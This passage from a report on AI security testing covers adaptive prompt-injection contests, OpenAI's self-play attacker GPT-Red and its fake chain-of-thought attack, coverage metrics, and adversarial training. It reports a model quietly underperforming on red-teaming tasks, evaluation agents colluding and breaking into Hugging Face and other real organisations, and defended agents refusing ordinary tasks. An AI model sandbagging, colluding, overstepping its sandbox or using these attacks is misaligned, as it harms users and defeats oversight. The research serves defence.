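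They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles, for a total of 945 contests. In the first round, attackers never beat Opus or GPT-5.4 and beat Gemini in 1 percent of contests. By the fifteenth round they had beaten Opus in 7.9 percent, GPT-5.4 in 9.5 percent and Gemini in 16.8 percent, and the totals were still rising. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published for the conference ICML 2026 gives a slightly higher range, from 8.3 to 19 percent.)

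A smaller experiment tested whether the attackers succeeded because they learned or because they had more tries. On three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave every attacker 15 attempts but gave only some of them a record of their earlier attempts. Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, but the difference is still large without them. In this experiment, learning from failure mattered more than the number of attempts.

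In one successful attack on the coding assistant, Opus refused to give the password when the attacker asked for it directly. The attacker then asked how to encode a database address, and Opus included the password in its explanation.

Another experiment, by Jain and colleagues, helps explain why static tests fail. They took the messages from 62 successful contests and sent them again, unchanged. The messages worked in 67 percent of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12 percent against the other two models. A fixed list of attacks collected on one model can therefore make a different model look safe when an attacker who adapted to it would still get through.

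The scenarios exaggerate the contrast between the first round and the later ones. Jain and colleagues revised them during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, and a scenario in which an attack succeeded immediately would have been of little use to them. The totals may also be too low, because the attacking models sometimes refuse to write attacks that a human would try.

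CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes work from January 2025, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, and argues for harder tests of whether an attacker can take over an agent. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the company Gray Swan ran a public competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute. In an example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a participant used several messages to get a medical assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records. Participants won money for such attacks, which the organisers added to later tests.

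### Is the record biased?

A team that breaks 12 defences can publish a paper about it, but a team that spends a year failing to break one may have nothing to publish. Attackers can also choose targets that look weak. Both effects could make defences in general seem worse than they are.

Two of the records avoid the worst of this problem because the attackers did not choose the sample. NIST fixed the list of 69 submissions before the competition began, and the ICLR conference decided which nine defences to accept. Nasr and colleagues chose their 12, and they say they left out a class of defence in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Their attacks would inevitably have failed against it in most of the scenarios, since planted text cannot change a plan the agent has already made. They add that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks. If we count the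 three examples they name as survivors, attackers broke 12 of 15 defences, or 80 percent.

Academic prototypes may be weaker than the defences companies use, but the evidence also includes commercial systems. Model Armor is a commercial Google product, and the search beat it in 90 percent of scenarios with Gemini. GPT-5 Mini was on public sale with whatever protection OpenAI had trained into it. EchoLeak got past a filter that Microsoft was running in a product.

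Companies can limit how often someone may try an attack, close suspicious accounts and have staff look at alarms. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left these protections out of their experiments because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how much trouble it would cause an attacker. A defence that fails their test may therefore still be worth having.

In the one scenario of their human contest that tested MELON, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.4 percent succeeded with MELON in place. If each submission is an independent try, an attacker needs about six tries for an even chance of success without MELON and about 173 with it. These results suggest that a company that notices and blocks an attacker within 50 tries would gain a lot from MELON. But this was the best result of its kind. With Spotlighting, the share of successful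 submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8 to 43.7 percent, perhaps because different people made the attempts.

When the automated search succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. A limit of ten suspicious messages per account would have stopped more than half of these searches. But an attacker could get round such a limit by practising on a private copy and then sending the victim only the attacks that worked. When Jain and colleagues re-sent old attacks to the same model, the attacks succeeded 67 percent of the time, which suggests this approach would often work.

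A defender that remembers earlier attempts is better at resisting repeated attacks. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model see the whole conversation in three scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 57 to 31 percent. This helps against a persistent user in a single chat, but it would not help an email agent whose attacker writes from a new address each time, unless somebody connects the attempts.

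### What rate remains

For machine-learning defences that have faced only static tests or borrowed attack programs, a failure rate of about four in five is a reasonable starting estimate. Seven of the nine ICLR defences failed, or 78 percent, and the corrected figure for language models is 80 percent. These figures are closer than one would expect from such small samples. Even if the nine were a random sample, they would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45 to 94 percent. Under the strict definition used here, a defence fails if a capable attacker with time to adapt can usually get past it, so the estimate is not the chance that a given email will get through.

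The rate depends on the kind of defence. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later text that contradicts earlier text, and successful attacks on the paper reviewer fell from 13 in 45 to none. The same paragraph made no difference to the coding assistant's password, which leaked in 18 of 45 contests both with and without it. A designer who had tested only the paper reviewer would have had good reason to expect, wrongly, that the paragraph would also protect the password.

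In cryptography, the comparable figure is about 30 percent in the first round and 48 percent after six years. Cryptographers have advantages that may explain the better record. They state exactly how much work an attacker should need, they can keep a design small enough for outsiders to study in full, and they have spent decades learning from one another's broken designs. A new kind of AI safeguard without these advantages is unlikely to do better at its first attempt.

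The same competition gives a rough idea of how much a first serious attack helps people choose a defence. Someone who picked one of the 69 submissions at random, before anyone had attacked them, had a 52 percent chance of getting a design that would still be unbroken in November 2023. After attackers eliminated 21 designs in the first round, a random pick from the rest had a 75 percent chance.

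## What do red teams find, and what do they miss?

A serious attack helps a defender only with the weaknesses it exposes, and defenders learn more from some successful attacks than from others. More training or a better filter may stop a new instance of a known attack, but a new kind of attack may need a new safeguard, and a new kind of harm needs a new test first. Most published red-team findings are new instances of known attacks, and two of the worst surprises of 2026 turned up in evaluations designed to test for something else.

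### An attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated red team that looked for ways to hijack the company's browser agent, so that OpenAI could fix them before criminals used them. In July 2026, OpenAI presented a much larger effort, a model called GPT-Red that it had trained to attack its other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) report that this training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training in its commercial GPT-5 models.

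The method is *self-play*, in which an attacker and several defenders train against one another at the same time. A round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching the web or editing code, and a harmful goal for GPT-Red, such as leaking private data.
2. It also picks one place for the attack, such as a search result or a file that an outsider could have written.
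3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what the defender did and revises the text.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that a real outsider could not have carried out.
5. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
6. Training adjusts both models towards whatever earned them rewards.

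Early in training, GPT-Red mostly wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. As the defenders learned to resist these, GPT-Red's success rate dipped and it switched to other attacks. More complex attacks appeared only later.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the system found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red teamers. GPT-Red had trained on other scenarios and goals, so it was not just repeating attacks that had worked in training.

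But the gap may overstate its advantage. OpenAI's post describes both figures as shares of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison as one of average attack success rates. If 13 percent is an average over human attempts, the share of scenarios that at least one person could beat may be much higher. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people beat every scenario. Practice against the target also explains part of the lead. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single untested attack, and did considerably better once it could query the target.

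The training seems to help with hard cases. Across ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

In all these tests, somebody had already chosen what GPT-Red should try to achieve, and usually where its text would appear. It could find new wording and methods, but it had no way to report a harm that nobody had thought of. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack it did not consider.

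### A new kind of attack, found twice

Of GPT-Red's attacks, the *fake chain of thought* has the strongest claim to being a new kind. Many models write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The planted text imitates those notes, and the model mistakes the attacker's reasoning for its own. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, Choquette-Choo compared this to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already checked it.

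OpenAI's researchers had not seen the attack before, and it worked against a wide range of models. In one of their tests, GPT-5.1 resisted it only 5.2 percent of the time. This failure mode was fully unknown, at least to OpenAI, since GPT-5.1 had received a good deal of training against prompt injection and almost none of it helped.

After the magazine published its article, a team independent of OpenAI got in touch. They had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time and called it chain-of-thought forgery. It was part of a winning entry in a competition that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in its open model gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first wrote about theirs. OpenAI also updated its paper to acknowledge the team's work.

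GPT-Red and the entrants in a public competition separately found the same attack, GPT-Red's most striking one, and that matters more than who found it first. This is mildly good news for defenders, like the overlap between bug hunters in dnsmasq. But it also weakens one of OpenAI's reassurances. Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review that nobody could easily train a copy of GPT-Red. That may be true, but the entrants found the attack without access to GPT-Red.

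### Where GPT-Red is weak

In early experiments, OpenAI trained the attacker against a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. This is to be expected when repeating a trick is rewarded as much as using it for the first time, because the reward then gives the attacker little incentive to find another.

OpenAI's remedy was to use many defenders, including some that were very good at resisting particular kinds of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that GPT-Red found against one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues report that the finished model's attacks were very diverse, but they base this on reading the attacks and give no count of the different kinds.

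GPT-Red has had less training on images, conversations that run over several messages, and jailbreaks. MIT Technology Review points out that human attackers would have little trouble with a back-and-forth conversation. A developer that relied on GPT-Red alone could therefore easily underestimate such attacks.

OpenAI has kept its human red teamers. Sometimes it gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and asks for every variation. It seems sensible to have people invent new kinds of attack and the machine generate examples of each. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, told the magazine that it would help to know where human testing is needed most.

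### One model, many failure rates

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026. On the company's hardest test of *direct* prompt injection, the new model failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier. (OpenAI calls an injection direct when a user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions.)

How safe the model looks depends heavily on which attacks it faces. The table combines results from OpenAI's post, its paper and the press.

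| Attacks used | Share that succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Recorded human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | about 3.8% |
| Fake chain of thought | 4.1% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% |
| Attacks and tasks held back from training | 11% to 50% |

The recorded human attacks are a static test, and a perfect score on one no longer means much. The bottom row is the hardest test and probably the most informative. For part of it, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how well they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back whole datasets and all agentic coding from training. The model resisted more than half of these attacks without having seen anything quite like them, which is a real gain. Some of the remaining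 failures are scoring mistakes, so the true failure rates may be lower.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that a 3.8 percent success rate leaves room for many successes over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 18 attempts and a 98 percent chance after 100. Wallace and colleagues say the test overstates how often attacks would succeed in practice, because it leaves out the other safeguards around a real product. Even so, the model itself would do little to stop an attacker who could send 100 emails unnoticed.

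OpenAI measured most of these rates with attacks from GPT-Red, so those rates can't reflect the danger from any kind of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

### Counting kinds of attack

*AutoPI* explains why a success rate can hide this problem. Let *R*<sub>*c*</sub> be the share of scenarios that a model survives when a determined attacker uses only attacks of kind *c*. An attacker who can choose freely will use the kind that works best, so the model's robustness is the lowest *R*<sub>*c*</sub> over all the kinds that exist. A test that covers only some kinds gives the lowest *R*<sub>*c*</sub> among those, which is never lower than the model's robustness and is usually higher.

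Suppose a model resists attack in 90 percent of scenarios when the attacker claims to be an authority, 80 percent when the instructions are in code, and 30 percent when the instructions imitate the model's own reasoning. Its robustness is 30 percent, because robustness is measured against the most effective attack. A tester who doesn't know about the third kind of attack will report 80 percent, and more attempts with the first two will not correct the error.

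An attacker that is free to try anything can still miss the kind of attack a model resists least. *AutoPI* cites figures from Google DeepMind for the model Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model survived in 60 percent of scenarios against a general attacker that adapted over 150 attempts, but in only 36 percent when testers restricted the attacker to one technique, disguising where the planted text comes from. A perfect attacker would never do better with fewer options. The general attacker must have spent its attempts on less effective methods, so the 60 percent partly reflects the limits of its search.

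As a remedy, *AutoPI* proposes reporting *technique coverage*, the share of known techniques with which an attacker succeeded at least once. Its catalogue has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, sorted by how an attacker builds the text. For instance, one class changes the apparent source of the text, and another makes the text harder to read. A language model writes an attack for each sub-technique, then reworks each failed attack up to three times, using feedback on what went wrong.

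The authors compared this sweep with other automated attackers on AgentDojo's office and travel tasks, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. One of these attackers, Climbing the Hill, is a model trained by reinforcement learning, and another, PIMiner, draws on a library of strategies it collected beforehand.

| Attacker | Scenarios beaten, at equal computing cost | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
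|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 10.4% | 5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| *AutoPI*, refining the fixed attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| *AutoPI*, sweeping the catalogue | 42.9% | 31 |

The sweep succeeded in about half as many scenarios as Climbing the Hill but found ten more techniques that worked. Over 99 percent of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. A defender who studied only those successes would learn a lot about false authority but little about foreign-language attacks, which worked for the sweep but not for any of the other research groups' attackers.

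An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers of successes. With 98 each, the sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5, so the sweep's lead over PIMiner was modest. Scoring an attacker with the catalogue that guided it is also somewhat circular. *AutoPI* separately measures how different the texts are, without using the catalogue. On that measure, PIMiner's successes were at least as varied as the sweep's over the full set of scenarios, but the sweep's were more varied on the scenarios that the fixed attack could not beat.

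Technique coverage also can't reveal unknown failure modes. A score of 31 out of 34 can show that a tester forgot a known kind of attack, but it doesn't account for techniques that nobody has put in the catalogue. When researchers discover one and add it, every earlier score falls.

### Searching for harms as well as methods

A red team can also start without being told which harm to look for. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red team that first reads the description of an agent and its tools. It lists places where an outsider could plant text, such as a calendar, and bad outcomes that the agent could cause, such as an unauthorised email. Then it maps the routes by which the text might lead to those outcomes, tests them and updates the map after each result.

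ASPIRE counts a vulnerability as unique if no earlier success had the same combination of outcome, method and place. Two model-driven "experts" propose the tests. One explores untried combinations, and the other repeats and extends what has worked. He et al. ran the experts separately and together against an agent built on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Search | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
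|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A developer who compared only success rates would prefer the exploiting expert to the exploring one and miss more than two-thirds of the vulnerabilities that the exploring one found.

The same thing can happen when a developer compares defences. In *AutoPI*, He and colleagues tested the agent with three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had attacked, and reported how many unique vulnerabilities each removed.

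| Defence | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | n/a |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 7.3% |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 12.5% |
| MELON | 51.0% | 18.8% |

MELON looks almost useless and PIGuard looks like the best of the three defences when they are judged by attack success rate, but MELON removed the most distinct weaknesses. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

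Some of ASPIRE's discoveries were in places a tester might not have thought to check. In one case, instructions planted in the title of an empty chat channel led the agent to invite outsiders to the workspace. In another, the agent gave an attacker lasting access to a company's private code, so the harm would have continued after the task ended.

ASPIRE's successes are not directly comparable with those of earlier tools, which beat the same agent in at most 0.7 percent of tests, because the earlier tools had to work with fixed user requests. ASPIRE also writes the user's request and can choose one that makes its attack easier. Users do make such requests, so the vulnerabilities are real, but the success rate depends on how often ASPIRE picks an easy case.

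The attacking model also affects which harms ASPIRE finds. The smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used methods about as varied as those of Gemini 3.7 Flash, but its successful attacks were concentrated on far fewer kinds of outcome. On a scale where 1 means an even spread across kinds of outcome, the smaller model scored 0.59 and the larger one 0.90.

ASPIRE takes its first list of outcomes from tools that can change something, from data the agent stores, and from private information it could reveal. The agent that hid a contract deadline would be a borderline case, because ASPIRE could detect that the agent marked the warning as read, but leaving a fact out of a summary doesn't change anything or reveal anything private.

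### What developers promise to look for

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

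One criterion was whether the company commits to looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, for example through open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a system without a fixed list of harms. Most companies scored close to zero. Their frameworks focus on dangers named in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describe no process for finding others.

Stelling and colleagues graded written promises, but a company may search more widely than it has promised to. It may also have a legal reason to keep its promises narrow, because California can fine a large developer up to \$1 million for violating its own framework. A developer that promises an open-ended search and does it badly might face a fine, a risk it could avoid by not making the promise. It is still unclear what would count as a violation.

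Developers also increasingly delegate red teaming to AI models. If a model finds no flaws, the system may be sound, or the model may not have tried to find any. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

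### Failures that nobody was testing for

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on how well they could carry out cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

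METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

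The evaluation could measure whether an agent had the skill to break into a system. The incident showed that agents would use that skill on a company outside the exercise, and that hundreds of them would work together when the barriers between them failed. A test of one agent against a practice target cannot show either behaviour. OpenAI also could not have learned from the score, whether higher or lower, that the evaluation was harming somebody.

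On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and that the incidents dated back to April. The main discovery in this case was about the test itself. People who score a simulated attack assume the target is simulated, and a successful break-in is scored the same way even if the target is real.

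In both cases, the evaluation did not measure the kind of harm that occurred. An engineer might have foreseen it by asking what would happen if an agent got out. But most red teaming tests what an attacker could make the model do, and here there was no outside attacker. GPT-Red, *AutoPI* and ASPIRE all plant hostile text and check its effects, so none of them would have tested for this kind of harm.

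### Releasing a system in stages

If testing cannot find every failure, a developer can try to catch the rest while they do little harm. In a *staged deployment*, the developer first gives a system to a few users or limits it to unimportant work, watches for failures, and fixes them before expanding its use.

GPT-Red, for example, practised on a simulation and then attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to \$0.50, to order an item worth over \$100 and offer that for \$0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards are being tested. The losses from a vending machine are small, but the same weakness in an agent that handled a large company's purchasing could be very expensive.

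Releasing a model in stages can reduce the number of harmful mistakes it makes before the developer stops the release. Suppose a new model makes a harmful mistake once in 100,000 tasks and will eventually handle 10 million tasks a day. If the developer releases it to everyone at once, it will make about 100 such mistakes on the first day. If the developer instead allows 10,000 tasks, then 100,000, then a million, and stops at the end of any stage in which a mistake has occurred, the model will make about four mistakes on average before the developer stops.

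This depends on the developer noticing the mistakes. If the developer notices only one in ten, the model has a one-in-three chance of passing all three stages and going into general use with the fault intact, and the average number of mistakes by the end of the first full day rises from four to about 43.

In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing a *long-horizon* model, one that works on a single task for a long time. Early stages are especially useful for such models because testing them beforehand is slow. If each trial takes a day, the 3,000 trials that the rule of three requires to bound the failure rate at one in 1,000 would take more than eight years with one copy of the model, or a month with a hundred copies.

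Some failures will not appear in a small release however carefully the developer watches. Criminals may not bother to attack a product until enough people use it, and the first users are often trusted partners who don't want to break it. Other failures occur only at scale. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents working together, which a trial with ten agents could not have shown.

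## Does each round of attack and repair make a system safer?

When a developer repairs a failure found in a red-team exercise or an early stage of release, the repair may stop only the attack that exposed it. For example, website filters blocked only the exact strings one tester had used, year after year. A repair may instead stop the whole kind of attack, as automatic size checks did for buffer overflows in web applications. Or it may move the weakness elsewhere, as chips and PINs did when card fraud moved from British shops to foreign cash machines.

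Repeating the old attack won't show which of these has happened, because it fails in every case. Someone has to try new attacks on the repaired system to find out.

### Adversarial training

The standard repair for an AI model is *adversarial training*, which means training the model on successful attacks so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI did this when it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. For an email agent, it works roughly like this:

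1. A red team, usually an automated one, attacks the agent and keeps every email that worked.
2. The developer puts those emails back in the inbox and has the agent do the user's task again.
3. A program scores the result as U × (1 − A), where U is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. The agent scores 1 only if it does its job and ignores the attacker.
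4. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model towards whatever scored well.
5. The developer mixes in ordinary emails, so that the agent doesn't learn to distrust everything.

This version uses reinforcement learning. In a simpler version, which uses imitation, the developer records what the agent does with a clean inbox and trains it to do the same with a poisoned one.

An engineer can read a software patch and see which cases it covers. But adversarial training changes numbers throughout the model, and nobody writes down the rule the model has learned. The model may have learned to ignore all instructions in emails, or only those in emails that say the user's task is already finished. If every attack used in training included that claim, either rule would produce a perfect score.

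### A larger haul and a weaker model

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a red team that finds more attacks provides better training material, using two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, and a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Of 560 training tasks, PISmith broke 68.75 percent at least once and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent and collected 4,282.

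They trained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. One was a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two were searches that could make about 250 attempts per task, including the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues had used against 12 defences. On 40 new tasks, the most successful method hijacked the model trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5 percent of cases and the model trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5 percent.

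He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with both ways of training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked. The right-hand column covers attacks collected by PIPETTE, their own system.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
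| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models, yet it produced the weaker agent in three cases out of four. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the result of 19 against 11 comes from a test of only 40 tasks. If the two agents had been equally easy to hijack, chance alone would produce a gap of eight or more tasks about one time in ten, and the gaps in the other rows are only one or two tasks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the larger collection did harm, but better evidence that two-thirds more attacks gave Qwen3-4B no clear benefit.

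### The same trick in new words

He and colleagues suspect that the attackers, like early versions of GPT-Red, kept reusing a few tricks that worked, such as announcing that the user's task is finished. Both PISmith and RL-Hammer have incentives for variety, but these reward differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its incentive by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text, and PISmith's incentive shrinks once its attacks start to work.

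To test this explanation, they had to count tricks instead of texts. A language model described how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Sparse dictionary learning, a statistical method, then reduced thousands of these descriptions to a few dozen basic tricks, so that each description combined only a few of them. One trick disguises the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list. Another language model rated from 0 to 1 how well these tricks explained an unfamiliar attack.

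If an attacker keeps discovering useful new tricks, this *explainability score* should keep rising. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising, or fell, after the first 50 of 250 training steps. These results fit the explanation, but nobody has checked the judging model's scores against human judgments. He and colleagues also don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

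Their remedy is to pay the attacker for new tricks. If E is the explainability score of an attack, PIPETTE adds a bonus of

A × (1 − E).

A successful attack earns a larger bonus when known tricks explain less of it. An attack with an explanation score of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing. The program rebuilds its list of tricks every 25 steps, so a new trick soon stops earning the bonus.

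With this bonus, the attacker broke 70.54 percent of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and collected 8,299 attacks, more than either rival. Its explainability score reached about 0.60. The agents trained on its attacks were the hardest to hijack in every row of the table, so a large collection doesn't harm training if it is also varied. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from variety, because the collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled them.

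### Resisting the attack and finishing the job

An agent can resist every attack by refusing to work. With no attack under way, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.21 percent of ordinary tasks before adversarial training and 15.46 percent after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. A repair like this limits what attackers can achieve, but it creates a new weakness because the agent no longer completes most of the ordinary tasks it could do before.

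Reinforcement learning did less damage, but the agent still completed only 29.90 percent of tasks. Part of the problem may be the score U × (1 − A), which is zero both for an agent that obeys the attacker and for one that resists and then gives up. Training therefore can't use the score to determine which mistake to correct.

PIPETTE therefore also scores individual words. During training, the developer knows which text the attacker planted, so a program can calculate how likely the agent would have been to write each word if told to ignore that text, and how likely if told to obey it. The word's score includes the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. This term is about +1.1 for a word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and about −1.1 if the probabilities are reversed.

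The agent also learns to check, before it acts, whether what it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned action serves something the user requested. With the full method, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 percent of ordinary tasks, up slightly from 61.86 percent before training.

He and colleagues then ran both searches against three models, using the same 40 tasks. Each cell below gives the share of tasks hijacked by the tree search, then the share hijacked by the evolutionary search.

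| Model | Before PIPETTE | With a rival trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5%, 17.5% | 2.5%, 12.5% | 0%, 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40%, 70% | 15%, 30% | 2.5%, 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50%, 92.5% | n/a | 5%, 10% |

These are large improvements, and the test was harsh in one respect, because He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B. But with only 40 tasks, the true rates are uncertain. No successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.5 percent (by the rule of three), and four successes with one between about 3 and 24 percent.

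The attacker was also a small model that had no information about PIPETTE. An attacker with that information would probably do better, as Nasr and colleagues' attacker did against MELON.

PIPETTE repairs the agent only once. He et al. acknowledge that a single round cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only in the repaired agent, and leave further rounds to future work.

### Nine rounds of Go

An older set of experiments shows what several rounds can achieve. They used Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best Go programs have long played far better than any human. Yet in 2023 researchers trained an attacker that amateurs could beat but that won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The attacker won by capturing a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe.

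In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied three defences against this ring attack. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because an attacker has few legal moves and a human can quickly learn to avoid the trap.

After KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to the program's training, the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker against the repaired program, which raised its win rate from 0 to 92 percent and took 8 percent as much computing power as the defence. They also exploited a different weakness with the *gift attack*, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. In February 2024 the developer added positions from these new attacks as well, but Tseng and colleagues trained another ring attacker that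 beat the May 2024 network.

Their second defence was repeated adversarial training. They trained the program against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved program, and did this nine times. Each new version of the program soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it had trained on, but the next attacker usually learned to beat it.

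They also tested whether the blind spot came from the program's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the new program also lost to ring attacks.

The table gives the win rates of newly trained attackers. A program that takes more search steps before each move usually defends itself better, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64 steps.

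| Program | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
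| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds helped. At 4,096 search steps, the original attacker had beaten the original program in 97 percent of games, while the separately trained attacker beat the repaired program in only 4 percent. But the final attacker in the series still won often at a much deeper search, with about a quarter of the computing power that had gone into the program.

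Nearly all the effective attacks were ring attacks. They differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, but a human would see them as the same kind of attack. The program seems to have learned from the repairs how to handle particular rings without learning what they had in common. The repairs therefore failed to stop new ring attacks, because each new ring was in effect a new kind of attack for the program.

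Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggested generating attacks with less computing power, for example through latent adversarial training, and using defences that keep learning while an attacker is at work. They also blamed a lack of variety in training. PIPETTE's bonus for new tricks addresses the same problem in language models.

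### One jailbreak, a thousand copies

If new attacks keep succeeding, a developer can at least try to limit how long each one works. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this for jailbreaks. Once the developer notices a successful jailbreak, a language model writes up to 1,000 similar ones with different harmful requests. The developer then uses these and harmless messages to train a filter that checks what users send.

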